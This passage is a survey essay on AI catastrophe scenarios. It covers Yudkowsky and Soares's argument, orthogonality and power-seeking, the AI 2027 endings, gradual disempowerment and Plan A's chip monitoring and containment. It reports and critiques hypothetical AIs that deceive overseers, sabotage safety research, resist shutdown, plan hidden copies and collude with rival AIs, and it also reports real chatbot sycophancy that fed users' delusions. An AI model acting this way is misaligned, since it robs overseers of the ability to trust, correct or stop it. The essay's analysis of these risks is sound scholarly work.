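Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

The economist Robin Hanson sets out their reasoning in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on Overcoming Bias. They argue that you can know how natural selection or training shaped a mind and still have little idea what it will want in new circumstances. Nobody who watched early humans would have predicted that people would want ice cream, or sex with contraception. So, they argue, nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once those systems are powerful enough to kill us.

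Soares gave a similar example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat well. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the same taste began to make them ill. The gap between what people wanted and what was good for them had always existed, but did little harm until technology gave them new options. In the same way, he argues, an AI's helpfulness today probably won't carry over once it can do far more.

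The analogy with evolution is imperfect because evolution had no plan, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it if they dislike how it behaves. OpenAI has compared training a model to training a dog, and most dogs turn out well. But owners are smarter than their dogs and can regain control when the training fails, which developers might not be able to do with a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots that feed people's delusions as evidence from real systems. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, describes a mechanic who wanted help with troubleshooting and translation. ChatGPT told him that he had brought it to life and was fighting in a war between light and darkness. Yet if you ask these models whether it is harmful to flatter someone who is close to psychosis, they answer yes and explain why. Another man, Allan Brooks, came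 out of his delusion partly by consulting a different chatbot, which immediately identified his claims as baseless. Journalists later found in tests that this chatbot could also feed delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "you don't get what you train for" and that a model can know what is right without acting on it.

The cases show that companies can't reliably make a model behave as they intend. They are weaker evidence that models have strange goals of their own, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that chatbots are not yet causing psychosis as a strategy. A simpler explanation is that people like flattery. OpenAI found that reducing it sometimes made users less satisfied, so a company that rewards its model for pleasing people should expect some flattery. Knowing the cause also makes the fault easier to fix. OpenAI first tried telling the model not to flatter, three days after a particularly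 fawning update in April 2025, but the flattery continued. The company then changed the training as well, and reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in under 6 percent of its test cases, down from 14.5 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares had expected companies to reduce the problem, and say that a patch would not fix the root cause. This frustrates their critics. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book offers parables in place of evidence, and that one of its three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI named Sable. Mechanize is an AI company with a stake in the matter, but it has a point. If failed fixes support the theory and successful ones don't count against it, it is hard to see what would. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that no experiment on today's models can settle how a far more capable one would behave. If so, today's chatbots cannot be strong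 evidence for their side either.

A more sympathetic reviewer, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of the book but thinks it proves considerably less than it claims. She reads it as relying on two unstated premises as well as the three it argues for at length.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, says the book's title was not meant as a claim of complete certainty. It compares the title to a warning you might give a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. It still calls extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

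### Can a very intelligent system have any goal at all?

Both accounts depend on a system that is highly intelligent but does not care about people. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues that wisdom need not come with intelligence, though many people expect it to. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at working out how to get things done, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis allows for a few odd exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

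Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports a stronger version with a thought experiment in which aliens offer you a fortune to fill a warehouse with paper clips. You could work out how to do it without caring about paper clips. A system that wanted paper clips for their own sake would have to solve the same problem, and wanting them would not make it harder. So a mind with a pointless goal would not need to be confused or defective.

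Some philosophers object that there are moral truths, and that a superintelligence would discover them as it would discover truths of physics. Perhaps it would, but it might not care about them, just as a con man may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. The objection works only if nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it, and philosophers have disagreed about that for centuries. Some chatbots can explain why flattery is dangerous while flattering a vulnerable user, which is at least a small hint that machines can understand a moral truth without being moved by it.

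A machine that was good at planning could take over without ever questioning whether paper clips were worth making. One might say that such a machine was not really intelligent, because intelligence includes questioning your own goals, but it could take over all the same. Even if it did question its goal, it might not give it up. People do give up goals on reflection, but usually because of something else they care about, as when a workaholic remembers his children. A system that cared about nothing else would have no such reason to change.

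A better objection is that an uncaring superintelligence could be possible without being likely. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds could exist, while companies build particular minds by training them on an enormous amount of human writing and then rewarding them for being helpful. The thesis removes the hope that a sufficiently clever AI would automatically be kind, but the case for alarm has to rest on the claims about training.

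### Why so many goals lead to power

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why a system with a harmless-sounding goal might be dangerous. He argues that sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue similar intermediate goals across a wide range of final goals. Steve Omohundro had made much the same argument in 2008. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't prove any while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it prove more theorems, and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then prove fewer.

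Whether a system would seek power depends heavily on its goal. A system whose goal is to translate one contract by noon would gain little from acquiring more resources. The argument for power-seeking is strongest for goals that have no natural end or take years to achieve, but companies have good commercial reasons to build systems that can run long projects. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 develops a drive for influence while training on huge projects like these, and even then only the collective of Agent-4 copies resists being shut down.

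A reason to do something can also be outweighed. Almost everyone has an instrumental reason to rob a bank, because money would help with nearly any plan, but most people have moral objections and the rest would probably get caught. The risk of getting caught shrinks as a system becomes more powerful. Agent-5 mostly follows the rules in 2027, when people could still shut it down, and its successor attacks in 2030, when they no longer can. Moral objections would then be the only remaining restraint, and whether a system has any depends on its training.

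Even a system that wanted resources might not need to kill people to get them. It could perhaps trade with people, or leave them the Earth and take the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss both possibilities in their book, according to *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. Trade seems unlikely to protect people, because a superintelligence would gain from it only while people produced more than the land and energy they used could otherwise yield. The second possibility is harder to dismiss, because the Earth is a tiny part of the available material and a system that cared about people even slightly might spare it. Kokotajlo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Agent-4 cares about human preferences as little as most people care about insects' preferences. If that assumption is wrong, people might survive, though perhaps only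 under conditions the machines set, which would still be replacement.

### The weakest links in the story

AI 2027 gives the lead to one invented company, OpenBrain, partly to avoid singling out a real one. If three or four companies were within weeks of each other, no single committee could decide the matter, and rival AI systems might expose one another's schemes. In the story, though, only DeepCent's system sees through Agent-5, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of exposing it. Competition would help only if at least one of the rival systems were loyal to people or thought it could gain more by exposing the others. It would also make a pause harder, since every company would have several others to worry about.

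The deception is more doubtful. Agent-4 must hide its plans for its successor from people who already suspect it, and it can do so largely because nobody can read its thoughts. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to spot and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". This may be the most useful point in the scenario, because companies have a choice over how their systems reason.

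Agent-4 is also oddly calm. It stays put because looking loyal will earn it more responsibility, even though it comes within two votes of losing the committee. A careful schemer would surely want a backup plan, such as a hidden copy outside the company. If an attempt to make one succeeded, a vote to shut down Agent-4 would no longer be enough, but a failed attempt might give the safety team the proof it lacked. Real misbehaviour has sometimes been far from subtle, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But such cases can't show that better schemers would be caught, because the clumsy ones are the ones people catch.

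The takeover also depends on political leaders continuing the race. After the leak, Congress, America's allies and much of the public want to stop, and a month later China offers to pause as well. The President would have to turn down a deal that most voters favour. People do behave like this in an arms race, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous and the rival is two months behind. The 2023 call for a moratorium achieved nothing, but no memo about a specific system sabotaging its own safety research backed it. The scenario treats the decision as close, and the other ending follows if two of the ten committee members change their minds.

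### What this branch needs

The assumptions below are in the order in which the story needs them.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within about a year | Stops the rapid version. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would still apply to a superintelligence that came more slowly |
| One project leads, with a rival close behind | Does not stop it, but changes who could prevent it |
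| Training gives the system goals that conflict with people's | Stops it. The system's owners could still misuse it |
| Those goals make it worthwhile to seize power | Stops it |
| Nobody finds convincing proof of the deception in time | Stops it only if someone also acts on the proof |
| Leaders keep using the system after a warning | Stops it if rivals halt too, and otherwise delays it |
| The system gains control before people can switch it off | Stops it |
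| Machines can maintain themselves without people | Stops the killing, or at least makes it self-defeating. People could still lose power |
| The system cares too little about people to spare them | Stops the extinction but not the loss of power |

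## Gradual replacement without a revolt

Unlike *AI 2027*, in which machines have to deceive the people who built them, scenarios of gradual replacement require no deception. Firms, ministries and households hand their work to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better at it, and eventually the institutions people live under no longer need people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work, taxes, soldiers and attention. Once machines supply these, they argue, the pressure to serve people fades, and this could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

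People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply by being necessary to them. A government collects less tax when workers are too sick to work, so it has a reason to build hospitals even if its ministers don't care about the sick. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

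### The economy

At present, people are on both sides of most transactions. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply your coffee because they want wages, and you can afford it because somebody pays you for your work. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

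Competition would push firms to replace people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay people a minimum wage and contribute to their social security, and few such rules apply to AI. The expectation of automation can also speed it up. If students think AI will soon do a radiologist's job, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then need the AI.

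*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how replacement might proceed at a large office-based firm. The firm first hires fewer graduates, because its existing analysts can do more with AI. In the next recession it lays off the remaining junior staff. Managers go later, and at a few firms the board decides that even the chief executive slows things down. Drago and Laine admit that this last stage is their most speculative, and that regulation, unions and inertia could delay the whole process.

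People could live comfortably under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They may grow richer through shares or state payments while their part of the economy shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food might become unaffordable even if entertainment cost almost nothing.

### The state

Rulers have long needed their subjects' money and military service, and have had to give something in return. States that needed skilled workers built schools. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in education and the rule of law helped South Korea and Taiwan turn from autocracies into democracies within two generations. If most tax revenue came from AI firms, governments would have less reason to invest in either.

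Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing them with drones would remove that check, and better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. AI could also draft laws and advise on what they mean. Elected politicians might come to rely on its advice, much as the managers do in the British government's Transformation Economy scenario.

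Many voters might welcome this at first, because it could reduce crime and petty corruption and improve public services. Governments would also worry about falling behind foreign rivals that had automated their armies and ministries.

### Culture

Ideas and customs compete for followers, and some harmful ones spread widely. But an idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear along with them, which has roughly limited the damage. If AI systems came to write, recommend and even read most of what circulates, a destructive ideology could spread without needing healthy human followers. AI could also find what holds people's attention much faster than people learn to resist it.

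Kulveit and colleagues' example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies could later be prompted into the same character with a few lines of text. It did little harm, and AI companies now usually modify their products to prevent it. Sydney therefore shows that machines can help an idea spread, but that people can still stop one. Culture seems the most speculative of the three mechanisms.

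### Why one institution may not rescue another

The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would replace one problem with another. Citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, just as it needed them less. Similarly, a government could protect culture by controlling what AI systems publish, but it could then use the same powers to silence its critics. AI companies, meanwhile, could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

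The tobacco example also shows that institutions can help repair harm as well as spread it, because governments did eventually tax and restrict cigarettes. With AI, this would depend on people noticing the problem while they still had the power to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI may own, taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and firms that ignored them would gain an advantage. They believe it is still possible to intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

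### Earlier versions of the argument

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had already described a slow catastrophe that would arise because machine learning helps people get whatever they can measure. For example, people might train an AI to act in ways that lead to videos they would rate as acceptable. Christiano thought the videos could still look fine after society had gone badly wrong in ways too complicated for the viewers to understand, which is another reason people might not object in time.

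The second part of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that try to expand their own influence. After the news site Vox summarised one of his scenarios as human irrelevance, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that his wording hid the robot armies that such systems would end up controlling. Christiano agreed there had been a miscommunication. He also thought the gradual phase could be brief, with perhaps a year or so between things going wrong and a robot takeover. Kulveit and colleagues cite him as a forerunner, although half of his scenario ends in a revolt.

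*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how production could continue without people. In the story, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading mainly with each other because they close deals faster. With robot factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods are so cheap that regulators, who judge companies by what consumers gain, cannot show any harm. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the web for basic needs and cannot stop it. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short, and humanity dies out.

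Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with automated banks and governments that demand detailed reports. The ending stays the same, because countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and he catches up. Similarly, repairing or shutting down one company's AI might not change where the economy is heading. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's later estimate, from 2024, of a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths in the decade after.

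It is not clear why Critch's companies would pursue production for its own sake. A loyal automated manager could compete just as hard and then pay the proceeds to the shareholders, who presumably want to survive. The scenario is more plausible if boards stop supervising their managers because every consultation takes time that rivals don't spend. A manager told to stop consulting the board could drift from what the shareholders wanted without disobeying anyone. That still falls far short of explaining why companies would use up the oxygen.

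The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gave a more general reason for the drift in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and some variants that spread faster than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, argues that AI systems meet these conditions and that selection often favours selfish traits. A trait counts as selfish if it expands an AI's influence at people's expense, even by accident. For example, an AI might help researchers build a cleverer successor that they understand less well. If this is right, careful developers might not be enough, because other developers' systems could spread faster. But selection can benefit people when they do the selecting, as when farmers bred cattle to be docile. The argument becomes more worrying if AI systems start choosing which other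 AI systems to use.

### A state that lives on AI

Drago and Laine use oil states as a precedent for the argument and call the AI version the "intelligence curse". Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of OECD governments' revenue on average in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards the oil states' levels as a sign that the curse had begun. They expect it to be worse than the oil version, because an oil state still needs people to run its industry, army and civil service, and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

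This example, with invented numbers, shows how the incentive works. A country taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent. AI then doubles the country's economy but cuts wages by two-thirds. The government can spend 10 billion either on schools, which raises wages by 10 percent, or on power stations for data centres, which raises profits by 5 percent.

| Invented figures, in billions a year | Before | After |
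|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 360 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 420 |
| Wages' share of revenue | 69% | 14% |
| Extra tax if it funds the schools | 18 | 6 |
| Extra tax if it funds the power stations | 4 | 18 |

Before the change, the schools more than pay for themselves and the power stations lose money. Afterwards it is the other way round. Companies also gain bargaining power. A firm that earned half of the profits could threaten to move abroad, putting 43 percent of the government's revenue at risk.

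But the government could easily afford to look after everyone. Raising the tax on profits from 20 to about 27 percent would maintain the old level of public spending and replace all the take-home pay that workers had lost. The example shows only that the treasury would no longer gain by investing in people. Ministers might still invest in them to win elections or because they think it is right.

### How good is the comparison with oil?

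Drago and Laine cite a comparison of two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 a person from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine add that AI surveillance and drones could make revolt hopeless, so rulers would have less to fear.

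Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine. It gets roughly a third of its revenue from oil, about the same share as the Democratic Republic of Congo gets from mining, yet it has one of the highest standards of living in the world. They cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. They accept that good institutions can break the curse, but doubt that many countries can build them in time.

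*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the comparison more crudely, claiming that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. More sensibly, it recommends that governments pass a tax on AI use now, while they still have an incentive to look after their people.

Evidence from oil-producing countries suggests that an established democracy might survive a large change in its revenue. But Norway has always needed Norwegians as soldiers, civil servants and nurses. No country has yet been in a position where the state needs people for none of these jobs, so the effect on a democracy is unknown.

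### Owners and voters

People could also live off capital instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example suggests relative disempowerment more than absolute. The example also offers little reassurance to people who own no capital.

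Competition among AI systems would not necessarily destroy property rights. AI-run companies would want courts to enforce their own contracts, and landowners would become richer as machines bid up the price of land, though tenants would not. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to preserve their property rights. That could happen, but without an explanation of who would take the property and why the courts would allow it, the argument shows only that people would become irrelevant while still living comfortably.

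*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes placing AI agents in companies with human owners, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. However, voting gives people less control if the officials and police who carry out the result are machines that citizens cannot understand or question. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and eventually outnumber human voters. People could prevent this by refusing robots the vote if they did so early enough.

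### Could loyal AI systems prevent it?

If AI systems did what people wanted, they could presumably warn people that humans were losing control. Shulman made a similar point to Christiano in 2019. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to improve alignment further and to undo harms such as manipulative social media. If people had lost the power to do this, he expected things to get much worse. He therefore doubted that partial control could remain stable for long, though he could imagine a patchwork in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan remained under human control. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

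This may be the best reason to doubt the gradual scenario, but a warning only helps people who can act on it. An honest adviser might tell a company's board that it was giving up too much control, and the board might continue anyway because it feared its competitors. Loyal AI systems could perhaps negotiate an agreement among the competitors. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with the competition. Poorer people might only be able to afford weaker delegates, which would matter more as wages fell.

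*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could instead cause a financial crash or a political revolt that stops the investment AI companies depend on. People might then get another chance to change course.

### What models and data show so far

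Economists have modelled parts of the process. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) considers increases of one, five and ten percentage points in private-sector automation. The largest would cut labour's share of income in the EU by about 8 to 10 points, depending on how public services respond. By comparison, labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about 5 points between 1975 and 2012. The paper's scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and even the largest fall is much smaller than the 50-point fall in the invented example above.

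Labour's share of US GDP may be less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. They say it has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, but *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that it fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent between 1987 and 2019. The paper also estimates that further automation would raise average wages but increase inequality because so few people own much capital.

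Rising wages would not rule out the gradual scenario. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Falling inequality would not rule it out either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a human economy alongside an increasingly self-contained AI economy. In its model, inequality among people rises for a while and may then fall, even as the human share of the total economy shrinks towards zero. To detect that decline, statisticians would need to track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, as Kulveit and colleagues recommend.

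*Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's study of disempowerment, also provides some evidence on how individuals use AI. Researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's view of reality, and for factors that might make this worse, such as the user's vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and about one in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorting reality. At the latter rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The researchers found signs that the harm had actually happened less often.

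The study covers just over a week of conversations with one company's product, and the transcripts don't show what users did next. It also doesn't measure the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Software development accounted for about 40 percent of the conversations and posed minimal risk by the study's measure, since a programmer who gets Claude to write code isn't being misled about anything. But a firm that hands its programming over to AI is taking the kind of step that makes up the gradual scenario. Humanity could be disempowered this way without anyone being deceived or manipulated, and the study's measure could still indicate little risk.

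### What this branch needs

For gradual replacement to happen, AI would have to become cheaper or better than people at nearly all work, including policing and administration, because people who remain essential to even a few important jobs can still strike. Competition would have to be strong enough that firms and countries that keep people in charge lose to those that don't, and agreements to limit replacement would have to fail. Governments would have to start neglecting people once doing so benefits the government, and voters would have to fail to stop this while they still have some power. Extinction would also require the machine economy to maintain itself and people to lose access to food, water or land, either because they could no longer afford them or because machines had destroyed them.

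Gradual replacement does not require an AI system that seeks power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than a single system.

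## Abundance with people still in charge

In most of the hopeful scenarios, AI ends up doing nearly all the work, just as it does in Critch's production web or the robot zones of *AI 2027*, but people keep control of it and share what it produces.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) argues that powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into the five to ten years after it arrives. He argues that AI could help cure most diseases, lengthen lives and improve how healthy minds work. Losey, in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, mentions depression and post-traumatic stress among the illnesses Amodei hopes to see cured. Amodei also thinks AI could speed up growth in poor countries and strengthen democratic institutions.

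This matters a great deal to people alive now. Suppose a cure for Alzheimer's disease would take another 50 years at the normal pace. A woman of 55 whose mother had the disease could not expect to benefit. If Amodei is right, she might have the cure by 65.

Amodei says it would take deliberate effort to share the benefits fairly. He has since put more weight on the dangers. In a 38-page sequel, described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our political and social systems are mature enough for such power. Neither Losey nor Axios describes a year-by-year path from today's companies to that world, but Kokotajlo's team has written two.

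### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* begins when the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes to slow down instead of continuing to use Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending second, to show a better outcome from roughly the same premises, and needed several attempts.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 have been communicating. The copies now have to message each other in English, and they struggle to keep their lies consistent. Researchers then isolate saved versions of the model from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its past work, and the answers contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of an AI and had hidden this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

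OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which has to think in English. The company avoids training those thoughts to look nice, since that would teach the model to disguise them. Because of the change, Safer-1 speeds up research on algorithms only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It also has bad goals, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way, but people can see it plotting. Researchers can therefore try many training methods and check how each one affects the model's thoughts. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which has the goals they intended. People can no longer follow the thinking of the next model, Safer-3, so Safer-2 checks it. Safer-3 designs a superintelligence, Safer-4, by April.

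Slowing down narrows OpenBrain's lead over China's DeepCent. To protect that lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra computing power lets OpenBrain slowly pull ahead again. China's AI, which is misaligned, then secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs design a peace treaty and a joint system to enforce it. Within a few years, poverty has ended, even in developing countries, and everyone who needs a basic income gets one.

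### How much luck this takes

Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and say they would not recommend many of the actions in it. Agent-4 has to be bad at improvising lies, and hundreds of researchers have to find a working training method in about three months. Rival chief executives also have to let their projects be closed, which they do in exchange for a place in the new leadership.

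The most worrying moment comes when Safer-4 arrives. Its test results look fine, but AI systems wrote most of the tests, and some researchers beg for more time and don't get it. People in the other ending also see reassuring results shortly before they lose control, and nobody in the hopeful ending has a reliable way to tell which ending they are in.

*AI 2027* also gives OpenBrain a comfortable lead over its American competitors. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) instead puts two companies only a month behind and explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted being shut down. A one-month lead would leave far less time for the interrogations and retraining that save everyone in *AI 2027*.

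### Rule by committee

In the slowdown ending, the AI follows the orders of an Oversight Committee made up of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee has to approve any change to the AI's goals. Every member can read every other member's conversations with it, so that nobody can get a superintelligence to help with a private plot. A few members fantasise about taking over the world, but they worry that their allies, or the AIs, would betray them.

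These rules protect the members from each other but do little for anyone else. The 2028 election is mostly fair only because enough of the committee votes to give both parties the same help from the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this could last. Once the public understood how much power the committee had, it would demand that power back, and the members would have to give it up or use the AI to end democracy. A member might warn Congress and force the others to share control. Or the committee might keep control, perhaps for good, because the AI could show it a safe and bloodless way to do so. People would still be in charge then, but possibly fewer than twenty of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible.

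### Plan A

In July 2026 the same team published a scenario that it would recommend. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A discussion of *AI 2040* lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. They call Plan A the least bad plan they know of. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists the alternatives they sketch more briefly, which range from racing at full speed to an indefinite halt, called Plan S.

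Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan assumes the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it realistically would, including by cheating. China therefore needs a reason to sign. The team argues that China is as worried as America about losing control of AI, and that it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Alexander wrote parts of the plan, but the opinions in the piece are only his own.

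| Date | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2028 or 2029 | After several frightening advances in AI, a US president proposes joint regulation and China agrees |
| Early 2030s | Both countries set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together |
| About 2035 | They stop at AI that matches the best human experts at almost everything |
| 2035–2040 | Enormous numbers of these AIs work on alignment, under guard |
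| About 2040 | People hand some powers of government to AI, and superintelligence follows |

The long stop in 2035 is the biggest difference from the slowdown ending. The AIs of that period don't have to be fully trustworthy, because the plan relies on containing them. They run in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying one out would take decades. Guards search visitors for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the plan postpones building one. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, the stop can continue.

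Kokotajlo (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, thinks a decade might not be enough if humans did all the research, but that a billion honest AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. Because the AIs might not be honest, the plan first allows several years for getting honest work out of them, with outsiders checking the results.

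### Finding the chips

Neither country would trust the other's promises, so each would need to see what the other is doing. This is easier with AI because training the best models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies design and few factories make. The two governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed buyers and would send inspectors to check.

Most existing chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors would find many of the others through sales records. According to Alexander, the team expects to find 98.5 percent of all chips this way. The countries would then move the chips to licensed sites with devices that show what they are being used for. These devices would take another year or two to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that the first set of hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and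 that monitoring would add at most about 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

Besides monitoring chips, which shows roughly what a company is doing, Plan A would make the research itself public. Companies would have to publish their models' design and how they train and try to align them. Only customers' conversations would stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the "beating heart" of the plan, because it is how regulators would know what to regulate. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 only when a whistleblower leaks a memo, whereas under Plan A outside researchers would have seen the warning signs as they appeared.

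### An economy that doubles every year

Plan A is a slowdown only compared with an intelligence explosion. Once AI can do most office work and design robots to do the rest, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year, partly for safety, since a small difference in growth rates soon becomes a large difference in power. In Alexander's example, if America grew at 150 percent a year and China at 100 percent, America's economy would have grown nine times as much as China's after ten years.

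In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader quotes a footnote in the plan, according to which the world economy grows by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. The reader suspected a typo and must be right. A 200-fold increase is between seven and eight doublings, which fits the limit.

By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone gets a citizen's dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold rise, while an economy that doubled each year would only have quadrupled in that time. The team ties the dividend to the supply of computing power, and Alexander says both figures already account for the extreme fall in the prices of most goods. Scarce things such as city-centre land would presumably stay expensive.

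*Additional research for Plan A*, by a member of the team, acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3 percent a year. If they are right, there would be no rapid increase in wealth to pay for the dividend, but most people would still have jobs.

### Keeping power spread out

The plan has no world regulator and no single leading project. Each country supervises its own companies, and because research is public, other companies can catch up. By the time AI reaches the level of top experts, several companies in several countries offer similar systems. Kokotajlo compares this AI to food with the ingredients on the label. A company that secretly trained its AI to favour one party would risk being found out, and its customers could switch to a competitor.

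This is a real improvement on the Oversight Committee. But one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why a government would leave the companies in private hands at all. The reader argues that a government would sign a treaty with China only if it believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need one, and in that case it would also want to take over the companies, which it already has the legal means to do. A government could prefer regulation to ownership, as it does with private airlines and nuclear power stations. Still, in the same team's slowdown ending, the president does roughly what the reader describes.

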